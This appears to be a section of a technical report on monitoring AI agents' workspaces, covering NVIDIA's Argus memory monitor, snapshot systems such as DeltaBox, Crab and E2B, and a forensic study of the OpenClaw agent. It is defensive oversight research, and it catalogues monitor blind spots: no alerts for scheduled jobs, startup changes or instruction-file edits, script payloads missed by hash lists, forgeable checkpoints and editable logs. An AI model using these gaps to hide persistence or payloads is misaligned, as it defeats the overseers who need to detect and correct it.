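Anonymous memory is memory that isn't backed by a file, and code that runs there may never have been on disk. NVIDIA treats a new executable area of this kind as a warning event, but it issues a medium alert when an existing area gains or loses permission to run code. Some JavaScript engines routinely change these permissions as they compile code, so an AI agent that uses a web browser or builds a website could trigger many of these alerts without doing anything unusual.

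A reverse shell is a command line that takes its instructions from a remote computer, usually over a connection that the compromised machine opened. Argus looks for a process whose standard input comes from a remote network connection. This sign is specific, and detecting it doesn't require a signature of the program involved. But it doesn't identify who is at the other end, and an operator would have to check whether the harness's own link to the workspace looks the same.

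### Persistence mechanisms without an alert

None of the 14 alerts is specific to a persistence mechanism. There is no alert for:

- a new job in the scheduler
- a new service that starts with the machine
- a change to the files that a command line runs when it opens
- a new key that lets someone log in later
- a change to the text files that hold an AI agent's standing instructions.

Kernel modules, which a rootkit can use to return after a restart, produce only information events when they load, change or unload.

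Some of Argus's general messages could still provide evidence. Suppose an AI agent schedules a Bash script to run every night at 3 a.m. When the agent saves the job, Argus may report that a file's content changed, but this is the same alert it gives for any source file the agent edited that day. Argus then has nothing to report until the job runs, when it can report the new process, its command line and the ID of the process that started it, which would lead back to the scheduler. The run wouldn't count as a foreign binary, because Bash is an approved program. An investigator who was already suspicious could reconstruct all of this from the events, but Argus would not necessarily have drawn attention to it.

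A background process that survives from one session to the next is also easy to overlook. Argus reports when the process was created, but it has no alert for processes that last too long, only for network connections that do.

DOCA Vault, a related NVIDIA product, checks each request to networked storage against a policy, using information from Argus about which process made it. NVIDIA writes that Vault can prevent unauthorised file creation and restrict which programs may run. That could stop someone from staging a payload or saving a scheduled job, provided the files are on storage that Vault controls. But the policy would have to distinguish the files an AI agent needs to create from those it shouldn't create, and in a coding workspace both can be scripts in the same folder.

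### The list of approved programs

Five of the nine high alerts depend on a list of approved programs and libraries. NVIDIA calls this list a runtime manifest, but in the settings it calls it an SBOM (software bill of materials) and describes it as a list of hashes. Some of the alerts also compare a program's size, folder and command-line arguments with expected values.

The list relies on the reasonable assumption that every copy of an ordinary AI service runs the same programs in the same way, since operators usually start these services as containers from a fixed image. If a server that answers questions with a language model runs a program that isn't in its image, something is probably wrong. The alert depends only on the program being new, so it can catch malware that nobody has seen before, which Livewire's and Google's signature checks can't do.

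The assumption fails for many AI agents. The following examples are inference, since NVIDIA doesn't discuss them:

- An AI agent asked to fix a bug in a C program edits the source code and compiles it. The result is a new binary with a hash that couldn't have been on the list. Running the tests sets off Foreign Binary Executed, and it does so again after the next edit, because the hash has changed.
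- An AI agent installs a Python package for data analysis. Such packages often include compiled libraries. If those aren't in the image, importing the package sets off Foreign Library Loaded.
- An AI agent writes a Python script and runs it. The program that runs is the approved Python interpreter, so neither alert applies. Argus might report Binary Executed Not as Intended if the list specifies the interpreter's arguments, but then it would also do so for every other new script.

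The third example matters most for staged payloads. The runtime manifest's data fields describe files in ELF, the Linux format for compiled programs and libraries, which scripts don't use. Argus may therefore miss a harmful script while flagging a compiled test program that is harmless.

Operators can reduce the false alarms by installing common packages in the image beforehand, so that those packages' hashes can go on the list. Newer versions of Argus accept a different manifest for each container, according to NVIDIA's release notes, so an operator could keep a strict list for a database and a looser one for the workspace beside it. A strict list may work well for an AI agent that only fills in web forms or answers e-mail, but nobody can list in advance what a coding agent will compile.

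### How many alerts would be genuine

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when real attacks are rare. NVIDIA's guide gives neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate, so the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose an operator checks 10,000 workspaces a day, and one of them really contains something harmful. The detector catches 90% of harmful workspaces and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day, the results are:

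| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful workspaces | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Harmless workspaces | 99.99 | 9,899.01 | 9,999 |
| All workspaces | 100.89 | 9,899.11 | 10,000 |

The chance that an alert is genuine is 0.9 ÷ 100.89, or about 1 in 112. At ten minutes per alert, investigators would spend almost 17 hours a day to find slightly less than one harmful workspace.

Catching more of the harmful workspaces would barely raise the share of alerts that are genuine. Even if the detector caught all of them, only 1 alert in 101 would be genuine. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise this to about 1 in 12. For half of the alerts to be genuine, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless workspace in 11,000.

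With an approved list, the false alarm rate could easily be far above 1%. If a fifth of the harmless workspaces compile and run a program, and each of those workspaces sets off an alert, about 1 alert in 2,200 is genuine. Investigators would probably soon stop reading the alerts.

Requiring two different alerts before anyone investigates can help a great deal, but only if the false alarms are independent. With two independent detectors that each have the original rates, about 45% of the double alerts would be genuine, although the chance of catching the harmful workspace would fall from 90% to 81%. But Argus's alerts often share a cause. An AI agent that builds and tests a program may change files, run a foreign binary and load a foreign library within the same minute, so three alerts together might be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

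With the same numbers, the probability that a workspace is harmful falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 99,000 when it produces no alert. This assumes that the 90% detection rate applies to whatever is in the workspace. If the monitor has no specific alert for scheduled scripts, its detection rate for them could be close to zero, and the absence of an alert would then be almost no evidence that the workspace is harmless.

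### Documented limits

NVIDIA has changed Argus considerably since its launch. In a 2025 version of the guide, NVIDIA listed support for x86 processors only and had no alerts for file changes or shell history. The guide for version 3.2.0, also from NVIDIA, added those alerts, and the newest one adds kernel module events and Arm processors. These limits remain:

- **Hardware.** Argus needs a BlueField-3 card or later, although the 2025 guide accepted BlueField-2. NVIDIA describes Sentry as running on BlueField-4.
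- **Operating system.** The newest guide limits Argus to Linux. NVIDIA was planning Windows support in 2025.
- **Hypervisors.** NVIDIA has tested Argus only with hypervisors based on KVM, according to the guide. A separate set of release notes from NVIDIA announces support for Hyper-V and VMware ESXi, so operators of those would be wise to run their own tests.
- **Maturity.** NVIDIA's *DOCA Services* rates Argus as "Beta". Twelve of the 16 services in the same list are generally available.

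The limits on virtual machines may matter most for AI agents. To inspect a virtual machine, Argus follows the virtual network device that the card provides to that machine. Argus can inspect Kata Containers, which put each container or group of containers in a small virtual machine, only if the operator has enabled support for NVIDIA's card. A microVM may lack a device from the card, in which case Argus might report the whole microVM as one process on the host and list none of the programs inside it. NVIDIA mentions microVMs among the environments that Sentry can inspect, but the Argus guide gives microVM instructions only for Kata.

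Argus also stops counting processes, threads, open files, memory areas and kernel modules at limits the operator sets, and it sends a message when it reaches one. A large software build could reach the process limit because it can start many processes at once. Anything beyond a limit may go unexamined, so an overseer would have to treat the message as a sign that evidence may be missing.

The card depends partly on the machine it monitors. It can need a setting in that machine's start-up configuration to read memory, and a change there might cut off its access. Argus has messages for such failures and for a missing kernel profile, so the loss of monitoring should at least be noticeable. Argus also needs permission to read all of the machine's memory, so an intruder who took control of it could read everything in every workspace on that machine. An intruder might attack any such monitor with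 the malformed records that worried Garfinkel and Rosenblum.

Argus's reports can be sensitive too. NVIDIA writes that Argus extracts only operational and security information and doesn't expose personal data. But command lines and shell history often contain names and file paths, and sometimes passwords, which would end up in the overseer's logs.

NVIDIA's guide covers running machines and doesn't mention snapshots. OpenShell version 0.1.6, released on 27 October 2026, added the ability to suspend and resume workspaces, according to Agent Security Index. If suspending a workspace moves its memory to disk, Argus would have nothing to read until the workspace resumes. Argus also sends out descriptions and hashes instead of a full copy of memory, so an overseer can't re-examine an old Argus log with better tools the way they could re-examine an old snapshot.

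Cost could rule out the arrangement for smaller operators. The French trade publication LeMagIT judged in *Avec OpenShell, Nvidia applique la logique « zero trust » aux agents IA* (2026) that the reference architecture currently looks expensive and laborious to manage.

### Speed and overhead

In its 2025 launch post, NVIDIA claimed that Argus detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than existing agentless tools and described its design as "zero-overhead". NVIDIA doesn't name the tools it compared Argus with or the attacks it timed, and no independent test of Argus appears to have been published.

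The speed claim could be true but not mean much. Google's service scans memory every 30 minutes, so a tool that ran every 1.8 seconds would already scan 1,000 times as often. It would find a lasting change sooner, but it would not find more kinds of change, and its false alarm rate could be just as high. The difference between milliseconds and seconds hardly matters to an overseer who inspects a workspace during a pause of several minutes.

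The overhead claim is plausible for the main processor, because the card does the decoding. Reading memory still uses some of the machine's memory bandwidth, presumably more when Argus scans more often or reads more. *doca argus*, a set of notes for the service's operators, includes a troubleshooting example in which "production host CPU is up noticeably since Argus started". The example is a question an operator might ask, not a measurement, but it suggests that the "zero" claim isn't reliable.

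The newest guide no longer contains the phrase "zero-overhead". It also omits a 2025 claim that Argus "remains invisible to attackers" even on a compromised machine. NVIDIA doesn't explain either change. An AI agent may not need to detect Argus anyway, since the guide is public and lists every alert.

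## Snapshot systems built for AI agents

Argus keeps no full copy of the memory it reads, but several systems built for AI agents save copies of running workspaces, some after every step. An overseer might be able to use these copies, though some leave out the records that memory forensics depends on.

### Why operators save workspaces

An AI agent edits files, installs packages and starts programs. Deleting messages from its conversation does not undo these changes. To return the workspace to an earlier point, an operator needs a checkpoint, a snapshot from which the workspace can resume.

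One use of snapshots is to recover from a crash. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Crab*, replayed recorded runs of tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and crashed each run once at a random point. When they restored only the conversation, 8–13% of the tasks still ended correctly. Restoring the files as well raised this to 28–42%. With their own system, Crab, which also restores running processes, all the tasks ended correctly. Many of these tasks evidently depended on something that existed only in memory.

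Snapshots also let an AI agent search by trying several actions from the same starting point and keeping the best result. Some training methods start dozens of attempts from one saved state. *Planarian* (2026), a system that also manages state on remote services, supports both recovery and this kind of exploration, according to the paper's conclusions.

Operators also want idle workspaces to cost less. In *Snapshots, copy-on-write, and the economics of agent sandboxes*, the software company Cortex describes how it saves a microVM when its AI agent is waiting for a person, destroys the microVM to free the host, and restores it when the person returns.

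Oversight is not among these uses. E2B recommends its snapshots for checkpoints, rollback, parallel attempts, avoiding repeated setup and sharing a prepared workspace. Even UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the checkpoints in its evaluation software as a way to resume after a crash. Wu and colleagues come closest, naming security auditing in their conclusion as a possible further use of Crab's method. The evaluations of Crab, DeltaBox and TimeTravelContainer measure speed, resource use and whether work continues correctly, but not whether an overseer could find concealed software in the saved copies. The copies' value for oversight therefore has to be inferred from their contents.

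### DeltaBox

Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox mainly for Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program repeatedly returns to a promising earlier state, tries a new action from it and uses the result to decide where to search next. It returns so often that slow checkpoints delay the whole search.

They tested DeltaBox on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects. Each search ran for 30 rounds and made on average 26.4 checkpoints and 27.8 returns to an earlier state. From one step to the next, only 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data changed. DeltaBox therefore saves changes instead of full copies:

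1. The worker, the process that carries out the AI agent's actions, finishes an action and waits.
2. DeltaBox forks the worker, which means creating a second process that shares its memory, and freezes the second process as a template. If the worker later writes to a shared page, the kernel first makes a separate copy of that page, so the template keeps the old contents. This technique is copy-on-write.
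3. DeltaBox freezes the filesystem layer that holds the latest changes and puts an empty layer on top for new ones.
4. In the background, CRIU, a Linux tool for saving running processes, writes the changed memory to disk in case DeltaBox later has to remove the template.

To go back, DeltaBox ends the current worker, selects the older filesystem layers and forks the template. Dong and colleagues compared this with two systems that save whole virtual machines, both set to save only changes:

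| System | Average checkpoint | Average restore | Share of total search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B, on the researchers' own server | 1,072 ms | 424.7 ms | 41.5% |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms | 46.3% |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms | 1–2% |

CubeSandbox spent 84% of its checkpoint time on memory. Files took at most 11% of any operation's time on the two slower systems. DeltaBox's checkpoints cause no delay because they run while the agent waits for its model.

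DeltaBox is this fast partly because it saves less. It runs inside a Firecracker microVM but does not save the guest's kernel or any files outside the task's repository. These omissions are serious for an overseer because Volatility rebuilds the process list from the kernel's records, which a DeltaBox checkpoint lacks. The checkpoint would probably also omit any hidden process that the worker did not start and any scheduled jobs, which Linux normally keeps in system directories. DeltaBox also makes its checkpoints with software inside the guest, so a compromised guest kernel could falsify them.

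An overseer could instead have Firecracker save the microVM's whole memory from outside. In the same tests, Firecracker's own snapshots, which also save only changes, took an average of 648 ms when combined with a disk snapshot.

DeltaBox can also delete checkpoints that the search can no longer return to, which might include the only record of what an AI agent did on an abandoned path. It can take a checkpoint before an AI agent runs tests and restore it afterwards, which removes whatever the tests left behind. An optional setting skips checkpoints after commands that appear only to read files. Such checkpoints made up 77% of the total in one measurement. These choices suit search, but an investigator would want to keep much of what DeltaBox discards.

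### E2B, CubeSandbox and TimeTravelContainer

E2B and CubeSandbox save whole virtual machines, including the guest kernel, so their snapshots suit memory forensics much better. In June 2026, *TencentCloud/CubeSandbox v0.3.0* (2026) added copy-on-write snapshots, cloning and rollback.

E2B keeps a paused workspace until the customer deletes it, so an overseer has plenty of time to inspect it. But a pause can fail if the host is still saving the previous snapshot. An automatic pause then retries for up to about two minutes. If the retries fail, E2B saves only the files and not the memory. E2B expects this to be rare and records it in the workspace's event log, so an overseer can tell that the memory is missing.

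Access to the memory may be a bigger obstacle. E2B's snapshot guide explains how to start new workspaces from a snapshot but doesn't mention exporting the memory as a file. Without that file, a customer would have to start a copy of the workspace and run commands in it, and a compromised kernel could make those commands return false results. Someone who runs E2B's software on their own server, as Dong and colleagues did, can presumably access the memory files directly.

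Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeTravelContainer*, describe E2B as saving files without live process memory, but E2B's own documentation contradicts this.

TimeTravelContainer copies a running container without writing its memory to disk. It is designed for tools such as chip-design programs, which can hold tens of gigabytes in memory and take minutes to reload. On one chip design, saving a session and loading it into a second copy of the program took 86.5 seconds, while TimeTravelContainer made a working copy in 1.03 seconds. The copies share memory until one changes it. With a larger design, six copies needed 40.9 gigabytes after some work in each, compared with 62.4 gigabytes for separate copies.

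TimeTravelContainer runs on gVisor, an ordinary program that imitates the Linux kernel for the software in a container. gVisor therefore keeps the records of processes and open files. A Linux kernel profile would probably not fit these records, but an overseer could get the process list from gVisor, much as they could get it from the host's kernel for an ordinary container. This works as long as nothing in the container has compromised gVisor.

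An overseer could also copy the container and examine the copy while the original keeps working. If the copy has to go to disk, TimeTravelContainer writes only the pages that the copy doesn't share with other running copies. An overseer who archived only that file could not reconstruct the container's memory, because the shared pages would be missing.

### Which steps change the workspace

Crab decides after each step whether there is anything new to save. A monitor in the host's kernel records changes to files, and Crab also checks which processes have started or ended and whether the remaining ones have changed their memory. Wu and colleagues used it with three AI agents:

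| AI agent and benchmark | Nothing to save | Files only | Files and processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Terminal-Bench | 87% of steps | 5% | 8% |
| iFlow CLI, Terminal-Bench | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| SWE-agent, SWE-bench | 75% | 25% | Almost none |

They also labelled 2,063 of the iFlow CLI steps by hand. In these steps, Crab missed no lasting change to files or processes, and it wrongly reported a file change in 2.3% of the steps without one.

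The commands themselves were a much poorer guide to what happened in the workspace. Shell commands made up 60% of the tool calls in the Terminal-Bench recordings, and only 1% of these commands used the syntax for starting a background process. A command that runs a Python script looks the same whether the script prints a number or leaves a server running. An overseer who reads only the log of tool calls would therefore often have to guess what a command did.

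Crab's results suggest that an overseer with limited time could concentrate on the minority of steps that leave changes behind, which would be about one step in eight with Claude Code. However, Crab deliberately ignores processes that start and end within one step, which snapshots between steps miss anyway. If the AI agent's own program runs inside the workspace, Crab also ignores changes to that program's memory, because they would otherwise trigger a checkpoint at nearly every step. Crab would therefore not count a payload held there as a change.

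Wu and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary tasks where nothing was trying to hide. Crab's monitor also depends on the host's kernel, through which it can observe every process in a container but not the separate processes inside a virtual machine. An overseer can't determine what a change means just from knowing that a file changed.

### Discarding the workspace between actions

Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *TenonAgent*, free memory by destroying idle workspaces instead of saving them. When the next action is due, their system builds a new workspace from the original image and a set of saved files. It does this only if:

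- a controller outside the workspace holds the conversation and the record of progress
- no later action needs a background program, open connection or command-line session from an earlier one
- every file that later actions need is in a directory set aside for saving
- the last action and all the processes it started have ended.

TenonAgent keeps the workspace if any condition fails or if it can't save the files. In tests on SWE-bench, 93.4% of the points between actions met the conditions, and all the points did on ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis. The other 6.6% on SWE-bench didn't necessarily involve a surviving process, because any condition could have failed.

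Destroying a workspace ends every process in it, including one that a rootkit has hidden from the process list. A persistence mechanism can survive only in the saved files or outside the workspace, so an overseer has much less to search. But TenonAgent destroys workspaces only when the host is short of memory. On SWE-bench, it did so about 397 times in 1,953 actions, so a background process could often have survived for several actions. The evidence in memory is also lost with the workspace unless the overseer copies it first.

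### Why a paused copy is more reliable

A running machine can change its memory while a tool is copying it. Suppose the kernel's record for sshd is on one page of memory and links to the record for python on another. After the tool copies the first page, python exits, and the kernel removes it from its process list and reuses the memory. The tool then copies the second page, so the finished copy contains a link to a process record that no longer exists. Software that follows the link may stop early or list a process that never existed, and an overseer could mistake either result for tampering.

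Cox, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *Secure, Consistent, and High-Performance Memory Snapshotting*, call a copy consistent if all of it, including the processor's registers, reflects a single instant. A hypervisor can guarantee this by pausing the guest, which stops anything in it from changing its memory. Cox and colleagues say that without a pause, malicious software can exploit mismatches between pages to hide its changes. They make the same criticism of using separate cards to read memory, as Argus does.

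Pausing a workspace causes little disruption while the agent is waiting for its model to respond. When the interruption matters, copy-on-write can shorten it by letting the guest resume almost at once. Cox and colleagues designed processor hardware that uses copy-on-write in this way and tested it by emulation and simulation. TimeTravelContainer applies the same principle in software.

Even a consistent copy can capture the kernel halfway through an update, so Cox and colleagues let the analyst choose a moment when the kernel's records are likely to be complete. DeltaBox partly does this by waiting until the worker has finished its action, but other processes and the kernel may still be active.

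### The cost of inspecting every pause

Suppose an AI agent works for 200 steps in a workspace with 16 GiB of memory, and an overseer takes a snapshot after every step. At the 1,072 milliseconds each that Dong and colleagues measured for E2B, the snapshots take about 214 seconds in total. In Wu and colleagues' recordings, the model typically took between 1.8 and 3.7 seconds to respond, so most of the snapshots could finish while the agent was waiting for the model.

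E2B reports much slower pauses, at about 4 seconds per GiB of memory. At that rate, one pause takes 64 seconds and 200 take more than three and a half hours. Dong and colleagues saved only changes and used their own server, which probably explains much of the difference. An overseer would need to measure the actual system before promising to inspect every step.

E2B also drops all active connections when it takes a snapshot. If the harness runs inside the workspace, this could interrupt its request to the model.

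Checkpoints take even longer when many workspaces share a host. Wu and colleagues found that saving 64 one-gigabyte processes at the same time took 47 seconds, even on fast local disks. With 96 workspaces on one host, a full checkpoint after every step made Claude Code's tasks take up to 3.78 times as long, because the workspaces competed to write to the same disks.

Storage is the other main cost, and it depends heavily on how much the system saves each time:

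| What the overseer keeps from 200 pauses | Memory data stored |
|---|---|
| A full copy from every pause | 3,200 GiB |
| A full copy only after the 8% of steps that change processes | 256 GiB |
| One full copy, then changes, if 12.2% of all memory changes per step | 404 GiB |
| One full copy, then changes, if 12.2% of 2 GiB changes per step | 65 GiB |

The second row uses Crab's result for Claude Code. The last two use the change that Dong and colleagues measured, which covers only process memory, not all of the guest's memory. The third row is therefore probably too high if the processes use only a small part of the 16 GiB. The fourth assumes that the processes use 2 GiB and that nothing else changes, which is optimistic because the kernel's own memory changes too.

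Disks are often larger than memory but change less. Cortex divides each disk into 16 MiB pieces, hashes each piece and stores identical pieces only once. Full copies of a 128 GiB disk from 200 pauses would take 25,600 GiB. If 20 pieces changed between pauses, Cortex's method would need about 190 GiB, including the original disk. An overseer could also use the hashes to skip inspecting any piece that hasn't changed from the operator's original image.

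When a system saves only the changes at each pause, a signature check can search just the pages that changed since the last inspection, although a new signature means searching the older data again. Rebuilding the process list requires the complete memory, because the list may pass through records that haven't changed for hours. To examine the 150th pause, a tool would have to start from the first full copy and apply 149 sets of changes. If one set is missing, any page whose last change was in that set will be out of date, and the copy will be as inconsistent as one from a running machine. Occasional new full copies limit the damage, but each takes another 16 GiB.

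The analysis also takes time. At Virtuoso's speed of 6.4 seconds per Linux process list, 200 listings would take about 21 minutes. The AI agent wouldn't have to wait for them, because the overseer can analyse stored copies later or on another machine. But to stop a harmful action before the next step begins, the overseer has to finish the analysis during the pause.

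## A forensic examination of the OpenClaw agent

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) tested what an investigator could learn from saved copies of an AI agent's disk. They chose OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant whose instruction files Pirch and colleagues had studied. They recovered the agent's settings, memories, conversations and commands from the disk copies alone, but establishing why it had acted was much harder.

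OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, runs continuously on the user's computer or a rented cloud machine. It receives messages through services such as Telegram and WhatsApp, sends them to a language model and executes the tools the model calls. These tools can run commands, control a browser, send e-mail or edit a calendar. OpenClaw had more than 360,000 stars on GitHub by May 2026, according to Pirch and colleagues, five months after its first code appeared there.

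OpenClaw's harness, called the gateway, keeps its records on the machine it runs on, so a copy of that machine's disk usually includes the conversation with the model. Operators can have OpenClaw run commands in a separate container, and a copy of that container alone would probably lack these records.

### How the study worked

Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw in a virtual machine running Debian Linux. They first read its source code to learn where it stores data. Then they performed actions such as sending text and voice messages, adding calendar events and having OpenClaw start subordinate AI agents, and saved a disk image after each one. A program compared each image with the one before and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared or changed its name, content or timestamps. After filtering out files changed by the operating system's background activity, they opened the remaining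 files and checked the contents against what they had entered.

An overseer with a snapshot from every pause could make the same comparison. The overseer would have to infer which action caused each change, which Gruber and Hilgert already knew, but their results make this easier. Gruber and Hilgert did not examine memory, so they did not have to deal with the semantic gap.

They sort the traces into five "planes", or categories of evidence:

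| Plane | What an investigator can learn | Examples in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | How the model arrived at an action, as far as its provider reveals this | Reasoning text in session transcripts |
| Identity and configuration | Which model, persona, tools and permissions the AI agent had | The main settings file; SOUL.md and IDENTITY.md |
| Knowledge and recall | What information it had accumulated | MEMORY.md, USER.md, daily notes and a search index |
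| Communication and input/output | Who exchanged messages with it, and what they could see | Session transcripts, received files and channel settings |
| Actions and effects | What it executed | Tool calls and their results; records of scheduled jobs |

The session transcript is the most useful source because it contains reasoning, messages and tool calls in order. It often survives deletion. In the version studied, deleting a session only renamed the transcript and removed it from an index.

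### Identity, model and tools

Reconstruction starts with the user's OpenClaw settings. The main settings file, openclaw.json, lists the model and the permitted message channels. Text files describe the assistant's persona and limits, and the transcript records any change of model during a session. OpenClaw also keeps dated backups of its settings, so an examiner can approximate the settings on a given day from the last backup before it. If consecutive backups date from 1 March and 10 March, the settings on 7 March were probably those of 1 March.

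It is harder to establish which tools the agent had available. OpenClaw distinguishes tools, which carry out actions, from skills, text files that explain how to use the tools for particular tasks. The session records may list the skills and the prompt text generated from them, but Gruber and Hilgert found that a separate report on the tools didn't always persist. The runtime log contained lists of tools sent to the model, but these lists had no session identifier, so an investigator has to match each one to a session by time.

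Each time OpenClaw starts, it deletes log files more than 24 hours old, so an overseer would want to copy the disk before restarting the agent.

### What the AI agent knew at a given time

OpenClaw's memory consists mostly of text files. When a user asks OpenClaw to remember something, it adds a line to a daily note named after the date. MEMORY.md holds long-term facts and decisions, and USER.md holds the user's preferences and current projects. A database can index the notes so that OpenClaw can search them by meaning.

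In the version Gruber and Hilgert examined, AGENTS.md contained instructions for the model to read the two most recent daily notes at the start of a session, while the program itself put MEMORY.md into the prompt. According to *Memory overview* in OpenClaw's current documentation, MEMORY.md and USER.md load at the start of a session, and the notes from today and yesterday now load automatically when the user starts a new session or resets one. If MEMORY.md is too long, OpenClaw shortens the copy in the prompt but leaves the file intact, so an overseer could find text on the disk that the model never received.

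OpenClaw doesn't save the complete text that it sends to the model at each step, so an investigator has to infer it. The session records sometimes list the files that went into the prompt, but the list may describe only the latest state. The transcript can help because it includes the contents of files that the agent read or edited with its file tools, but it doesn't include changes that the user made in a text editor. When a conversation outgrows the model's context limit, OpenClaw replaces older messages with a summary, which adds more uncertainty. The transcript marks where this happened.

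Regular snapshots would remove much of the guesswork about files, since each one contains the text at that moment, whoever wrote it. But the overseer would need the snapshot that matches what the model loaded. If a file loads when a session starts at nine and the user edits it at ten, the model may still be working from the nine o'clock version at eleven.

### What the AI agent did

Each tool call in the transcript has the same identifier as its result. For a shell command, the result can include how long the command ran and whether it succeeded. Gruber and Hilgert built a program that combines these entries with the logs and settings into one timeline.

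The program also checks for missing records. The runtime log separately records when each tool starts and finishes, so a call that appears in the log but not in the transcript may mean that someone altered the transcript. This is a cross-view comparison, like those used to find hidden processes. It covers only recent activity because the log is short-lived, and it would miss a call that someone had removed from both records. The AI agent may be able to edit both, since they are ordinary files on its own machine. An overseer therefore has good reason to want a tamper-resistant log as well.

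Scheduled jobs have their own run histories, which show actions that did not immediately follow a user message. When OpenClaw delegates a task to a subordinate AI agent, that agent's transcript labels the instructions as coming from a user, although another AI agent wrote them. An investigator has to follow the link to the parent session to avoid attributing them to a person. OpenClaw may delete its summary record of a delegated task within an hour, but the transcript often remains.

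If a command's effects are unclear from the transcript, comparing the snapshots from before and after that step would show which files had changed. The snapshots record the results of events whose order is given in the transcript, so the two sources are most useful together.

### Text files as a persistence mechanism

When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder in their experiments, it sometimes created a job in its own scheduler and sometimes edited HEARTBEAT.md, a text file of tasks that it checks periodically. The choice depended on the context that the model received. Both are persistence mechanisms because they take effect later, but a search for scheduled jobs finds only the first. That search has to include OpenClaw's own job list, because Linux's scheduler would have no entry for the job.

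A search for scheduled jobs and start-up programs would also miss OpenClaw's other instruction files. *MacAgentBench* (2026) reports that OpenClaw adds seven workspace files, including HEARTBEAT.md and USER.md, word for word to the end of the model's standing instructions. On a fresh installation, the seven files totaled about 414 lines.

AI agents that write software use similar files. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Memorix*, describe several ways in which these files reach a model, and the table combines them with those in OpenClaw's documentation:

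| Where the text is | When the model receives it |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw's MEMORY.md and USER.md | At the start of a session |
| OpenClaw's daily notes | After a new session or reset, if they are from today or yesterday; otherwise when a search returns them |
| A project's main rule file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | Before the first step, in full |
| A file that the rule file imports | Together with the rule file |
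| A rule file in a subfolder | When the AI agent uses files in that subfolder |
| A skill | Name and description at the start; the rest when the model requests it |
| Any other file | When the AI agent reads it |

An overseer can't assume every such file affects the agent's behavior. Zhang and colleagues gave AI agents nine tasks, each with a rule to follow, and ran each task four times. With the rules in CLAUDE.md, the coding agent Claude Code complied in 32 of 36 runs. With the same rules in AGENTS.md, which Claude Code ignored, it complied in 14. In some of those 14 runs, its default behavior probably matched the rule, since another agent followed two of the rules without receiving them. In one task, the file stated which rule had the highest priority, and none of the tested agents respected that priority in any run.

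The overseer has to know which files a particular harness loads, and even a loaded instruction may not work. But text can have a wider range of effects than a scheduled job, because the model can apply one sentence to many tasks.

These files may also grow without deliberate edits. By default, OpenClaw runs a regular job that moves selected material from the daily notes into MEMORY.md, and before it summarises a long conversation, it prompts the model to save important context. A remark from one conversation can therefore influence sessions weeks later. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, warns that harmful text saved in an ordinary session can take effect long after that session ends, and that filtering the current prompt doesn't remove it. The survey found that researchers had paid more attention to accumulating and retrieving saved information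 than to controlling or correcting it.

OpenClaw partly protects against this by recording where tracked memories came from, keeping material from untrusted sources out of the regular transfer to long-term memory, and excluding files marked as untrusted from the prompt. But it accepts handwritten notes without further checks because, according to its documentation, any process able to edit the memory files already controls the workspace. That is reasonable for a personal assistant whose owner edits the notes, but it doesn't help an overseer worried about what the AI agent itself might write there.

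Comparing the files with those in the operator's image would reveal every added line, and a person could read a few hundred lines fairly quickly. Deciding which lines matter takes longer, because memory files are supposed to change. The text file changes whether the assistant saves its user's time zone or a harmful instruction.

### Telling purpose from state

To judge whether the task called for a script found in a snapshot, an overseer needs records of what people asked for and what the AI agent had read.

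In an invented example, an overseer finds a script that shrinks photographs and a new line in HEARTBEAT.md with the instruction to run it every Friday. Both are harmless, but the files don't show whether anyone wanted them. The overseer then checks the other records:

1. The standing instructions allow the AI agent to create files but don't mention photographs.
2. In the conversation, the user wrote on Monday that the club newsletter was too large to e-mail, and asked for help.
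3. The tool calls show that the AI agent then listed the newsletter's folder, found several very large photographs, wrote the script, ran it and edited HEARTBEAT.md.
4. A daily note from two weeks earlier contains the sentence "The newsletter goes out every Friday." The transcript from that day shows that the user had asked the AI agent to remember this.

The conversation and the tool calls explain the script, but the weekly run looks unrequested until the overseer finds the note. Gruber and Hilgert suggest classifying each action as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous request, started by the AI agent on its own, or indeterminate. The script fits the second class, but investigators could reasonably disagree about whether the weekly run fits the second or the third. If the note had come from a web page instead of the user, the same line in HEARTBEAT.md would be more suspicious.

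The overseer would also have to check that the note reached the model. A note that old no longer loads automatically, so either the transcript should contain a search that returned it or MEMORY.md should contain a copy. If neither does, the explanation is plausible but unsupported.

In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that language models often ignore this difference when they act as investigators. The researchers took 64 cases from saved runs of an AI agent in a simulated bank. They asked two models which earlier records contained a particular value, such as an account number, and which of those records the agent had cited. The citations were short labels, and in one condition the researchers left out the table that linked labels to records. Without it, the evidence could not support any answer to the second question in 28 cases. Anthropic's Sonnet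 still named a source in 26 of them, and 22 of those answers were correct.

A test that scored only correctness would have counted those 22 guesses as successes. Supplying the table led both models to give more supported answers, so an overseer needs the links between records as well as the records themselves. However, Yun and colleagues tested only whether a record contained the value and whether the AI agent had cited it, not whether the record had influenced the model.

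The reasoning text can help reveal that influence, but it may be incomplete. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash detailed and useful. However, OpenClaw can save only what the model's provider sends, and providers of leading models often send a summary and an encrypted version of the full reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert also cite research showing that models' stated reasoning frequently omits cues that affected their answers, so a stated reason is evidence about purpose, but not proof.

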